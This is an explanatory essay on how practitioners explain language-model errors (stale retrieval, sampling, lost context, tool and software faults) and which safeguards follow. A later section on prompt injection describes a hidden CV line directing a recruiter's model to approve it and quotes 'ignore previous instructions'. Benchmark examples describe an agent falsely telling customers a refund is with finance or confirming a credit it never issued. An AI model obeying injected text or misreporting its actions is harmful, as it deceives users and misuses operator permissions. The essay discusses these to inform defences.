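# How practitioners explain AI errors, and the safeguards those explanations lead to

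## Folk theories and the ways a language model goes wrong

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting text piece by piece, and some of what they write is wrong. People who rely on these systems at work explain the errors to themselves and their colleagues. Their explanation influences whether they reword the question, supply a document, switch on a filter or ask someone to check. If the explanation is mistaken, the precaution may not address the actual cause.

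Suppose a clothing shop gives customers 60 days to return a coat, but its support chatbot tells one of them that she has 30. Several different faults could produce this same answer, so she can't tell from it what went wrong. The model may never have learned the shop's rule and filled in a common one. The software may have fetched last year's policy page. The shop may have included the 60-day rule in its instructions, but the instruction dropped out of the model's input during a long conversation. Or a bug in the software around the model may have lost the message in which the customer said what she had bought. Sometimes the rule isn't written down. The fictional retailer in *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a test of how well developers build support agents, has records that contradict each other and a few rules that only the head of support knows.

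### Explanations, causes and safeguards

A folk theory is an informal explanation of how a system works that guides what a person does with it. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the speaker's sophistication, so specialists hold folk theories too. Examples include "It only predicts words, so it made the number up" and "It must have read the old page", the second of which may well be right. In focus groups for *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) found that laypeople built their theories from terms like "machine learning", their own sessions with chatbots and analogies with familiar objects. Researchers who collect folk theories mostly want to know how people perceive a system, as *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) notes, and leave aside whether the theories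 are correct, a question that requires evidence about the system itself.

A mental model is a person's picture of a system, which they use to predict what it will do. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) describes this picture for generative AI as including what information the system has, how it tends to fail and how it will respond to an ambiguous request. Mental models overlap with folk theories. When a support manager blames the old policy page for a chatbot's error, she is using a folk theory, and her mental model includes the expectation that the chatbot will be wrong about anything that changed this year. She is also a practitioner, someone who uses or deploys AI in their work but did not build the model. Lawyers, clinicians, product managers and application developers can also be practitioners.

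A failure cause is the step in the model or the surrounding product which, if changed, would have prevented the error. The idea comes from work on AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn a failed run into a successful one. Several mistakes in one run can meet that condition, and Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest as a convention. For example, a shop that kept an outdated page online and told its chatbot to follow every page to the letter could have prevented the coat error by fixing the page or changing the instruction.

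A safeguard is anything people do to prevent, catch or limit an error. Deleting old policy pages is a cause-specific safeguard because it works only if an old page caused the error. Having an employee approve every refund above a certain amount is cause-neutral because the employee can stop a bad refund whatever caused it. However, the review takes the employee's time, and its reliability depends on how well the employee knows the rule.

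### Inside the model

When the customer types her question, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, chunks of text that are often parts of words. The model receives a code number for each token, not the letters themselves. This makes no difference for most questions, but *SubTokenTest* (2026) documents errors in tasks that need precision at the level of single characters. Checking a long order code is plausibly such a task, and the user would see the error as one wrong character. Tokens can also make a model look stubborn. Different token sequences can spell the same word, and *Say Anything but This* (2026) reports many "phantom edits", in which a model asked to change a word replaces its tokens with others that spell the same word.

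The model uses the tokens to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training on a very large body of text sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, and the weights then stay fixed while people use the model. A small shop's return rule may not appear in that text, but the model can still assign "30 days" a high probability because many shops offer it. The customer sees only a confident number, but the answer is a hallucination in the narrow sense, meaning fluent output that is false or unsupported by its source. People commonly use the word for almost any AI error. Instead of giving a number, the model could have abstained, meaning declined to answer or said that it did not know.

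Next, the software picks one token from the list and repeats the process for the following one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model gives "30" a probability of 0.7 and the correct answer, "60", a probability of 0.3. At T = 1, 30 in 100 customers get the right answer. At T = 0.5, about 15 in 100 do, and near T = 0 everyone gets "30". Lowering the temperature makes the chatbot more consistent but, in this case, wrong more often.

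In practice, chance affects whether a model completes a task. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested models as support agents for a fictional bank on 97 tasks. In one set-up, GPT-5.2 completed 24.7% of tasks on a single attempt, but the probability of completing a task on all four attempts was 13.4%. Part of that drop may reflect the simulated customer, also a language model, whose wording could vary between attempts. Whether the variation comes from the model or the customer's wording, it looks to a user as if the system has forgotten an answer it used to know.

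### Around the model

The model works only from its weights and its current input, which has a maximum length called the context window. Before each reply, the product assembles this input from the conversation so far, any documents it has fetched, and the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. When the material no longer fits, the product has to cut some of it. The software in Shi and colleagues' bank test discarded the oldest quarter of the accumulated search results and left a note that the agent could search again. This happened in only 1% to 3% of runs with one model. A product that cuts the oldest text without such a note could lose the 60-day rule, and the chatbot would then seem to the customer to have forgotten its instructions.

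Products can also store information outside the model and put it back into the input later. Lin distinguishes this external memory from the weights and the context window, because users tend to confuse the three when they say that a chatbot "remembers". Stored memories can cause errors of their own, even when each memory is accurate. One risk in *MemEvoBench* (2026) is that an agent recalls full refunds for lost parcels and extends them to customers who signed for the goods, which is another way to misstate a refund rule.

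A system prompt can instruct a model to say something false. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the operator tells the agent never to say that a refund was denied, and to say instead that the request is with the finance department, though nobody has sent it there. The benchmark marks a reply that follows this instruction as wrong. A customer who learned the truth might well call the reply a hallucination, even though the false statement came from the operator's instruction.

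Products usually give a model company rules through retrieval, which means fetching documents and placing them in the input for the model to use in its answer. Many products search by similarity of meaning, which does not reliably distinguish new documents from old ones. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that when a policy changes from 30 to 60 days, the old and new versions get almost the same similarity score for a customer's question.

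Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how an outdated page affects a model's answers. They collected 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy. To isolate the effect of the page, they counted only questions that a model answered correctly with no document, and then supplied an outdated one. A Llama model then got 30% of its questions wrong, and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt also said to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Someone who believes that chatbots invent things might add that instruction, which would cause more errors when the page is outdated. Printing dates on the material helped only a little. Stating explicitly when the old guidance stopped applying worked much better, with the largest Qwen model switching to the current answer in all 50 test cases.

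A model can also fail when it has the right documents. With the best search method Shi and colleagues tried, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 24.7% of the bank tasks. When the researchers put exactly the necessary documents into its input, it completed 39.7%. Better search could therefore have prevented some of the failures, but the model still failed about 60% of the tasks when it had the documents it needed. Newer models have passed both figures; the best score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which uses the same bank setting, was 51.3% in December 2026. An analysis of 200 errors in *FAIR-RAG* (2025), a question-answering system, attributes 31% to the model answering wrongly after it received the correct evidence.

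When a request needs an action, such as looking up an order or paying a refund, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that the product carries out. The model may choose the wrong tool, fill in the wrong account, misread the result or report an action that never took place. Another task in the Era by Eon benchmark is to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, although no connected tool can issue credits. If the agent wrongly confirms the credit, the customer gets a message but no money, just as she would if the payment system had failed after a correct call.

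Before a reply reaches the customer, it may pass through a guardrail, a separate filter that inspects the model's input or output and blocks what it flags. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* describes a filter that can end a reply while the model is still writing it. In an earlier version, Anthropic told developers that no refusal message came with the interruption and that the application had to supply one. If it doesn't, the customer sees a reply that breaks off partway. The model itself can also refuse. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose official app overwrites some replies on politically sensitive subjects, while training has built other refusals into the model's weights. A user of the app can't tell which of the two stopped the answer, but because DeepSeek published the weights, an outsider can run the model without the app and compare.

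The ordinary code that connects all these parts has bugs too. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe one they found while testing a gateway, a program that passes messages between applications and models. Two processes handling the same conversation at once each read the history, added a turn and saved the result, and the second save erased the first one's turn. Every request was marked as successful. They noticed the bug only because a separate measure of how consistently the model kept to its role fell without explanation. A second bug merged the data of separate tool calls into one garbled request. In both cases the model had worked correctly on what it received. Their catalogue has only five entries, so it shows that such bugs exist but not how common they are.

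### Telling look-alike errors apart

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples of errors whose causes are hard to tell from the answer alone. Each question asks about the prison sentences of two defendants, and each answer gives only one of the two sentences. In the first case, the search had not found the passage with the missing sentence. In the second, the search had found it, but a program that re-sorts the results ranked it too low to reach the model. In the third, the model mixed up the two defendants' cases and gave one defendant's right to appeal in place of a five-year sentence. A user could reasonably call all three omissions, but fixing them would mean changing the search in the first case, the re-sorting program in the second and the model in the third.

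A record of every step helps, but even specialists struggle with it. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours labelling the failures in Zhang and colleagues' collection, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, planted the faults themselves, so they knew where each one was. They took questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had answered correctly over several searches, spoiled the result of one search and let the model carry on. They then tried two methods of finding the spoiled search in each failed run. In one, a language model read the record of the run and was given the correct answer to the question. The other repaired one search at a time. When the spoiled search was the second or third, the two methods identified it in only 25% to 48% of failures, though the samples were small (36 and 21 runs). The spoiled search is hard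 to identify because one bad result changes the searches that follow, which then look faulty too.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, conclude that a label assigned by reading a finished record cannot separate a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They propose changing the suspected cause, holding everything else fixed, and running the system again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends the same approach under the name differential testing. It also recommends a verdict of "unresolved" when the evidence fits more than one cause.

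A test of a suspected cause has to change something that would affect the answer only if that cause were responsible. Pasting the 60-day rule into the chatbot's input would probably correct the answer whether the model had never learned the rule or had read an old page, so it wouldn't distinguish between the two causes. Asking once with the old page and once without any page would, provided the model knows the rule. Answers can also change by chance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated task in which a tool failed at random. With a failure rate of 5%, 9 of the restored runs differed from the original, and with 20%, 20 did, because the saved copy didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers. One corrected answer after one change is therefore weak evidence, and both versions need several runs.

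| Step | Typical error, as the user sees it | A change that tests for this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting into tokens | One wrong character in an order code | Put spaces between the characters and ask again |
| Next-token probabilities | A fluent, false rule with no document behind it | Ask with no documents, then with the current rule supplied |
| Sampling | "30 days" on one try, "60 days" on the next | Repeat the identical input many times, at several temperatures |
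| Limited context | The chatbot ignores something from early in the conversation | Put the lost text back into the input |
| System prompt | A false statement that matches an instruction | Remove that instruction and nothing else |
| Retrieval | An outdated rule, or half an answer | Swap in the current or missing page; also ask with no page |
| Tool call | A confirmed refund that never arrives | Replace the tool's result with a known correct one |
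| Output filter | A refusal, or a reply that breaks off | Send the same input with the filter off |
| Surrounding software | Lost messages or garbled actions, with no error notice | Send the complete conversation straight to the model |

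## How a wrong explanation can lead to a wrong safeguard

Suppose the clothing shop's support manager hears about the customer with the coat and wants to prevent a repeat. She calls the answer a hallucination, assumes the model made up the rule, and adds a line to the system prompt telling it to follow the shop's documents. If the chatbot had read last year's policy page, the new line will probably make the error more common, as in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues.

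She labelled the error, inferred a cause, chose a safeguard and then looked at the result. She could have gone wrong at any of these steps. The label may cover several causes, the supposed cause may be false, and the safeguard may fail even if the cause is right. If customers rarely complain, two weeks without a complaint after the change will look like success even if the change did nothing.

Beyer (2026), in *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, puts much of the blame on the label "hallucination", which Beyer says lumps together six patterns of error. Beyer identified them by naming the errors that recurred over more than 660 hours of using Claude for legal research. In one pattern, the model fills a gap in its knowledge with something plausible. In another, it brings in associations from its training that don't apply to the case.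 Beyer recommends supplying more source material for the first but says this makes the second worse. The list comes from one person's project, and Beyer wrote it up with Claude's help. Beyer also inferred the causes from the conversations, so these explanations are folk theories too, though more detailed than "it hallucinated".

### Thermostats and home computers

Long before chatbots, researchers studied how folk theories guide people's use of technology. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), Kempton interviewed 30 Michigan households about energy in general, then held eight interviews focused on heating, with 12 people in total. He found that people had two theories of the thermostat. In the feedback theory, which engineers accept as simplified but essentially correct, the thermostat is a switch that turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it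 is warm enough. The furnace runs at one speed, so a higher setting doesn't produce heat any faster. In the valve theory, the thermostat works like a gas pedal, and a higher setting produces more heat per minute. Two of the 12 people held the valve theory in full, and at least three more held part of it. From these interviews and two other small studies, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least some of the valve theory.

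People with different theories might use a thermostat differently. A man Kempton calls Bill, who held the valve theory, said that in a cold house he might turn the dial up high to get a lot of hot air quickly, then turn it down. Kempton had hourly records of thermostat settings from 26 houses in New Jersey. In one house the setting changed mainly when people woke, went out or ate. In another it changed at least hourly whenever someone was awake, as it might if the residents thought they had to balance the heat by hand. But Kempton couldn't interview these residents, and he notes that a family arguing about the temperature might produce a similar record.

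Although the valve theory is wrong about the furnace, it often leads people to do the right thing. It implies that a house needs a higher setting in cold weather, which is good advice in many houses because some rooms get too little heat. It also correctly implies that lower settings use less fuel, which gives people a reason to turn the heat down at night. One woman's husband reasoned from the feedback theory that reheating the house in the morning would use more fuel than turning the heat down had saved. He was right about the thermostat but overlooked that a cooler house loses less heat. Kempton thought that converting everyone to the feedback theory might waste far more energy than it saved, because people might stop turning the heat down at night.

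A practitioner can make the husband's mistake with a chatbot. She may know that it answers from the documents it retrieves and conclude that adding the new policy page will fix the coat error. But if the old page stays online, the search may still return it.

Folk theories can also be hard to change. During the interview, Bill worked out part of the feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace switched itself on and off. Seven months later, he told Kempton that he had forgotten the theory and had probably gone back to his old habits.

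People's theories about home computer security also affect which advice they accept. In *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (2010), Wash identified eight folk models among home users, four of viruses and four of hackers. People used these models to choose security software, to decide which expert advice to follow, and to justify ignoring some of it. Someone who thinks hackers only go after the rich could reasonably decide that advice about protecting an ordinary home computer doesn't apply to them. But attackers also want ordinary computers, which they link into networks called botnets and use to attack others. Wash argues that botnets are hard to eliminate partly because they exploit gaps in people's models. The shop's manager might likewise skip advice about deleting old pages, because she thinks her problem is an AI model that makes things up.

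In *Influencing Mental Models of Security* (2011), Wash and Rader concluded, as Kempton had, that a technically wrong model can still produce good decisions. They proposed research on how to shape people's models without turning them into experts. For *Too Much Knowledge?* (2015), they surveyed a large representative sample of US internet users. People with weak beliefs about viruses and hackers were the least likely to say they protected their computers. A definite but partly wrong belief may therefore be more useful than a vague one. However, the survey relied on self-reports and can't show that the beliefs caused the behavior.

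### Lin's six misconceptions

Lin uses four distinctions to trace folk theories about language models to the mistakes they cause. The first is between the task a model was trained on and the finished product. The second is between the probabilities the model has learned and any single answer drawn from them. The third, already mentioned, is between the weights, the current input and external memory. The fourth is between doing a task well and being an agent with beliefs and intentions. Each of the six misconceptions Lin describes contains some truth but blurs at least one of these distinctions.

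| Misconception | What is true in it | Mistake it leads to | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's just autocomplete" | Training begins with predicting the next token | Dismissing what the model can do with tools | Judge the whole product, including its tools and settings |
| "It's the average of the internet" | The model learns its probabilities from a vast body of text | Treating bland answers as inevitable | Vary the prompt and the sampling settings |
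| "It only repeats its training data" | Models sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Treating every answer as copied | Check whether the text is in fact copied |
| "It remembers everything about me", or "nothing" | The weights stay fixed, but the product may store data | Expecting it to learn from chats, or assuming that it stores nothing | Find out where the product keeps information |
| "Safety training is a removable filter" | Some products do have separate filters | Assuming that anyone can undo the training at no cost | Measure what the training changes, with the filters held fixed |
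| "It thinks like a person", or "It understands nothing" | Models do many tasks well without human-like minds | Crediting it with beliefs, or dismissing its abilities | Describe the tasks it does reliably |

In one of Lin's examples, language models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44 on a set of genomics questions. GeneGPT, which connects a model to public biomedical databases, scored 0.83. Someone who attributed the low scores to the models being autocomplete might have given up on the task, even though database access would have helped.

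In another example, the problem seems to have been how people worked with the model. In a 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two points higher on diagnosis than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial, the doctor and the model assessed each case separately before the model combined the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, against 75% with conventional resources. Lin credits the new procedure. This compares two separate trials, so it isn't conclusive, but a hospital that blamed the model for the first result might have bought a better model and kept the procedure that was limiting its doctors' accuracy.

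Lin also applies the matrix to journals' rules on AI. The Association for Psychological Science (APS, 2023) tells authors that some models learn only from text published before a certain date "and therefore present an incomplete picture". A model's weights do stop changing once training ends, but the warning doesn't distinguish the model from the product, which may search for current material. An author who thought the cutoff date was the only problem might trust any chatbot that can search the web, even though a search can also return outdated findings. Lin wants the author to ask whether this particular system retrieves current sources and how anyone has verified its main claims.

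The warning probably does little harm, because APS also requires authors to verify the content and citations that a model produces. This checking catches outdated findings as well as invented ones, whatever the author believes about training dates.

APS also bars editors from sharing information about submitted manuscripts with generative AI. *Misleading AI guidance in psychological publishing* argues that bans like this rest on oversimplified claims about language models. Lin objects that products differ in what they store. An online chatbot may keep a copy of the manuscript, while a model on the journal's own computer needn't send it anywhere, yet the rule treats them alike. But APS gives the confidentiality of peer review as its reason and doesn't explain how it thinks models store text, so the rule may not come from a misconception. Editors can also follow the ban without finding out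 how each product handles data, although it rules out some safe uses.

Lin offers no data on how often misconceptions lead to bad rules. Rules based on a sound explanation can also fail. In one analysis that Lin cites, about 70% of journals had AI policies, most of which required authors to disclose AI use. Authors in journals with policies used AI for writing about as often as authors in journals without them, and few disclosed it.

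### A misleading analogy in computer security

Specialists can choose the wrong safeguard too, especially when a new problem resembles one they know well. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that a model will read. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The attack looks like SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website form. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C reports that many web security specialists assume the two work the same way.

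Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input, so the database never runs that input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. A developer who trusts the analogy with SQL injection may expect some product to fix prompt injection just as completely, and then give the model powers that would be safe only with such a fix. David C warns against products that claim to "stop" these attacks. He also distrusts filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword them endlessly.

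David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with special permissions that an outsider tricks into misusing them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model will always be open to such tricks, so developers should assume that some attacks will succeed and use ordinary code outside the model to limit the damage. One rule is that when a model reads text from an outsider, it should have no more permissions than the outsider has. A support chatbot that reads a stranger's email then can't pay out a refund, whether the stranger tricks it into trying or it tries by mistake. David C also recommends recording what the model does, since a series of failed tool calls may come from an attacker who is still refining the method. If the remaining risk is too high, the organization may have to do the job without a language model.

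David C bases his argument on how models work and what he has heard from colleagues, and he doesn't count how many systems have the wrong defenses. His explanation comes close to one of the slogans Lin criticizes, because he writes that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". But training can make a model more likely to put its operator's instructions first. David C lists that approach among the defenses under study, and says that clearly marking outside text can make attacks harder. Neither defense guarantees that an attack will fail, so the limit on permissions makes sense even if his account of the model is too simple.

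### How many errors a safeguard removes

Limiting a chatbot's permissions is a cause-neutral safeguard, and so is checking every answer. Adding a missing document is cause-specific. To compare safeguards, the manager needs to know what share of the errors each cause produces, and what fraction of those errors the safeguard removes. Multiplying the two for each cause and adding the results gives the share of all errors removed:

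R = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + s₃e₃ + …

A safeguard that addresses one cause removes s × e of all errors, where s is that cause's share of the errors and e is the fraction of that cause's errors that the safeguard removes. As an invented example, suppose that 40% of the chatbot's "hallucinations" happen because the model doesn't know a rule, and that adding the missing documents removes 70% of those and no others. The fix then removes 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of the total. A manager who hears that it "removes 70% of hallucinations" will expect two and a half times as much. If missing knowledge causes only 10% of the errors, the fix removes 7% of the total.

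A check that catches half of all errors, whatever their cause, does better than either. For the documents to match it, missing knowledge would have to cause about 71% of the errors. The fix may also have a side effect. Suppose that the new documents include a few outdated pages, which increase the errors from that cause by a fifth. For every 100 errors before the change, the safeguards would then remove these numbers:

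| Cause | Errors | Removed by the documents | Removed by the documents, with the side effect | Caught by the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | 40 | 28 | 28 | 20 |
| Outdated page | 30 | 0 | −6 | 15 |
| Instruction lost from the input | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Software bug | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 28 | 22 | 50 |

However, the check takes more staff time. Suppose the chatbot gives 1,000 answers a week and gets 50 wrong. Without the side effect, the documents prevent 14 of those errors, and the shop does the work once, apart from keeping them up to date. The check catches 25, but an employee who spends two minutes on each answer needs more than 33 hours a week. If the shop did both, the documents would leave 36 errors and the check would catch half of them, leaving 18, provided the remaining errors are no harder to spot.

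A check that applies to every answer can still catch some kinds of error better than others. If the employee compares the chatbot's replies with last year's policy page, she will approve any reply based on that page. In the example, she would miss all 30 errors caused by the outdated page and catch 35 of the other 70. She needs to get the current rule from somewhere other than the page the chatbot read.

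## How people explain AI errors in interviews and questionnaires

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), Shoufan and Esmaeil asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at one university three open questions: what examples of hallucinations they had seen, how they identify hallucinations, and whether they know why language models hallucinate. Other researchers have asked graduate researchers, lawyers, software developers and ordinary chatbot users similar questions.

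### What people count as a hallucination

The students' examples went beyond false statements. Of the 87 comments that described a specific problem, nearly a quarter concerned citations that were wrong or didn't exist. Invented information was the next most common problem, and 14% of the comments were about answers that were incomplete, too general or irrelevant. Students also complained that a model ignored an attached file, added assumptions they hadn't made, or kept returning to the same wrong solution. Some mentioned sycophancy, meaning that the model agreed with a student who was wrong.

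No single safeguard catches all of these errors. Looking up every reference would expose an invented paper, but it wouldn't show that an answer is missing a step or that the model never received an attachment.

The list also depends on what people can notice. Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect that false citations came first because students can easily check whether a paper exists. The students mostly reported errors in programming and other technical subjects, where they know the material and can run the code. An incomplete answer gives them nothing to look up, so omissions may be more common than the students reported.

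The wording of a question also affects the answers. The students had to give examples of "hallucination", so their answers can't show which word they would have chosen themselves. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people about misleading answers from ChatGPT and gave them a list of categories. The two most common problems were over-simplified answers (reported by about 54%) and outdated ones (42%). People who are asked for an example of a hallucination might not think of either.

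Lawyers reported a similar mix of problems. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a test in which experienced public defenders in New Jersey submitted 100 queries to NotebookLM, a retrieval-based application. The main problems were false citations or references, incomplete or wordy answers, and a poor grasp of legal nuance. The paper also cites an interview study in which 85% of public defenders doubted, for the same reasons, that AI could reliably verify research.

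Researchers sometimes group different kinds of AI error together. *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* (2025), an interview study of developers who adopted the tools early, puts "Hallucinations and Incomplete Responses" under one heading and counts six interviews that raised it. A reader can't tell how many of the six developers had encountered invented code and how many had received only part of an answer.

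### The idea that the model searches a database

Some of the engineering students thought that a model looks up answers in a database and makes something up when it finds nothing. One wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data". The paper's abstract says "many" students held this view, but its discussion says "some", so it is unclear how common the view was even among these 63. A few students believed instead that models hallucinate because they have no database of verified facts.

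Some lawyers seem to have drawn a riskier conclusion from the same comparison. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), lawyers in the early US court cases over AI-invented material often said they had thought the tool was equivalent to Westlaw, a curated legal database. Lawyers who believe this expect every case to be real and have no reason to look it up, whereas a student who expects the model to fill gaps with inventions has a reason to ask for a source. However, these lawyers were defending themselves before judges who could punish them, so they may have overstated their ignorance. The excuse has become harder to use since 2024, because bar associations now tell lawyers to understand the limits of these tools before using them for clients.

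Ordinary users also trust the sources behind an answer without reading them. For *Where Information Comes From*, CNTI, a research centre for news and technology, interviewed people in the US and India who use chatbots at least weekly. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library". Most interviewees took linked sources as proof that an answer was accurate, and few opened the links every time. One American felt no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

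CNTI connects this trust to the way people talk about chatbots. Someone who says a chatbot has "read" a page tends to assume its summary matches the page. Some interviewees told the chatbot to use only "verified" sources, but a good source doesn't guarantee an accurate summary. Users can test the summary by opening the link and finding the relevant sentence, whatever they believe about how chatbots read.

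Shoufan and Esmaeil call the database theory a misconception because a model generates text and doesn't retrieve stored facts. That is true of the model alone, but in a product that uses retrieval, "it found the wrong page" may be the correct explanation of an error. People who hold the theory are wrong when they expect complete data to end the errors. The fictional bank's support agents failed most of their tasks even when they had every necessary document, and the public defenders got false citations from an application that uses retrieval.

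### Prediction, training data and bugs

The engineering students most often blamed the way a model generates text. In more than 40% of these comments, students said the model predicts the next word from statistical patterns. Others said it has to give an answer whether or not it has one, or that it never checks what it writes. In a further 20 comments, students blamed the training data. Half of those comments mentioned gaps in the data, and most of the rest mentioned errors the model had learned.

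Shoufan and Esmaeil want teachers to replace the database theory with an explanation of next-word prediction. But a model predicts the next word when it is right as well as when it is wrong, so this explanation doesn't help a user decide which answers to doubt. It supports checking everything important, a safeguard that works whatever the cause of an error. The training-data explanation is more specific, because it implies that errors will be more common on obscure subjects. A user who believes it might supply the missing facts or check those answers most carefully, and would be less careful with well-known subjects.

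The students may also have looked up their explanations, since they answered online and one mentioned "doing some research" first. They answered under their own names in an academic setting, so they may have given the textbook answer they thought a lecturer wanted, and may rely on a different explanation in their own work.

Two other explanations that Shoufan and Esmaeil call misconceptions have some merit. One student thought that hallucinations come from errors in the code. Code errors can't explain every false answer, but a bug in Pandey and Singh's gateway did cause it to lose messages while the model worked correctly. A user who suspects a bug might send the developers a record of the conversation. That would help in a case like this one, but it would achieve little if the model had never learned the rule.

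Another student wrote that models hallucinate "when tokens get very large", perhaps meaning when there are very many of them. A classmate suggested that lengthy conversations affect the model's "memory retention". Someone who believes either explanation has a reason to start a new chat and restate the important facts, which can help if the product has cut an early instruction from the input. A technically wrong explanation can lead to a useful habit, as with the valve theory of the thermostat.

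### Blaming the prompt

People have blamed AI errors on their own wording since the early days of ChatGPT. Participants in *Prompt Your Mind* (2023) thought that the quality of an answer depended heavily on how they phrased the question, and a small group of the engineering students said the same. This explanation leads directly to rewording the prompt.

Rewording requests was also the most common practical response in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, where 32 of the 36 graduate student workers interviewed described it. One had asked for a recipe that used only the ingredients at home, but three times the model suggested buying more. The student learned to write more specific requests and felt that this worked.

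Another student spent two hours rewording a request for statistical code without success, then learned the operation from documentation and videos in half an hour. The student explained, "I did not understand the concept well enough". The prompt may well have been the problem, but the student had to learn the statistics before writing a better one.

In *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Zhan and colleagues, four interviewees who tried to correct ChatGPT reported an improvement and five did not. ChatGPT's answers also vary by chance, so a person who rewords a question and gets the right answer may credit the new wording even if repeating the original question would have worked.

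Knor (2025, *Error Imaginations*) asked 24 German university students in two focus groups about AI errors in political information. The students attributed the errors to technical limits or user mistakes. Knor argues that both explanations draw attention away from the companies responsible. They could also lead a user to overlook the operator's part in an error, such as instructing the chatbot in its system prompt to say something false.

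People do blame companies in other settings. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants eleven scenarios, each with one manipulative reply and one neutral one. Participants held companies, the model or users responsible for the manipulation. They often accepted flattery as normal chatbot behavior, whereas some of the engineering students had listed sycophancy as a hallucination. Users who see flattery as normal have less reason to distrust a chatbot when it agrees with them.

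Shoufan and Esmaeil asked students about causes and checks separately and don't report which answers came from the same student. This table therefore lists the responses that each explanation would justify, which may differ from what people who give that explanation actually do.

| Explanation | Who gave it | Response it would justify | How the response can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| It searches a database and invents what it can't find | Engineering students | Ask for the source, or add the missing document | The source is real but doesn't support the answer |
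| It works like a curated database | Lawyers in court cases | Trust the citations | The cited case doesn't exist |
| It predicts likely words | Engineering students, graduate workers | Check every important claim elsewhere | Checking takes time, and the theory doesn't say where to start |
| Its training data has gaps or errors | Engineering students | Supply the facts, and take care with obscure subjects | A familiar subject gets no check |
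| The prompt was unclear | Engineering students, graduate workers, German students | Reword the prompt | The answer improves by chance, or the user lacks the knowledge to ask |
| The code has a bug | An engineering student | Report the conversation to the developers | The software worked and the model was wrong |
| The conversation was too long | An engineering student | Start a new chat | The new chat lacks facts that the old one contained |
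| It can't think or understand | Engineering students | Keep tasks that need judgment for people | The user gives up on tasks the model does well |

### Asking the model again

More than half of the engineering students' useful comments on detection described an impression, most often that an answer seemed illogical or unexpected. The other 46% described checking the answer. Of these, 70% involved an outside source, such as lecture slides or a test run of the code, and 30% involved asking the same model to elaborate, name its sources or state its confidence. Asking for sources makes sense if the model looked the answer up, and asking for its confidence makes sense if its stated confidence tracks how likely it is to be right. The students' reports can't show whether models answer such questions reliably.

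Some students repeated the question. One reasoned that if the answer keeps changing, the model is probably guessing. This fits the prediction theory, and a changing answer is indeed a warning, but a stable answer may still be wrong. Suppose again that the shop's chatbot says "30 days" with a probability of 0.7 and the correct "60 days" with a probability of 0.3. If a customer asks twice in separate chats, she gets these results:

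| Two answers | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both "30 days" | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% |
| Both "60 days" | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |
| One of each | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% |

Out of every 100 cases, the two answers agree in 58, and both are wrong in 49 of those. If the chatbot reads last year's policy page on every attempt, its answers may all agree.

People also disagree about what a changing answer means. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) describes how five participants reacted to several different answers to the same logic puzzle. Three began to doubt that the model could reason logically. One dismissed its output as "word salad", while another found the varied responses "very lifelike". Five people are too few to show which reaction is typical, but their reactions show that users can explain varying answers differently.

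Another popular check is to ask a second chatbot. This seemed to be the most common check among CNTI's interviewees, and 12 of the 36 graduate workers used it. Using two models is a better test than using one if they make different mistakes. If both have learned that shops usually allow 30 days, or both use the same outdated page, they will give the same wrong answer.

### What technical training changes

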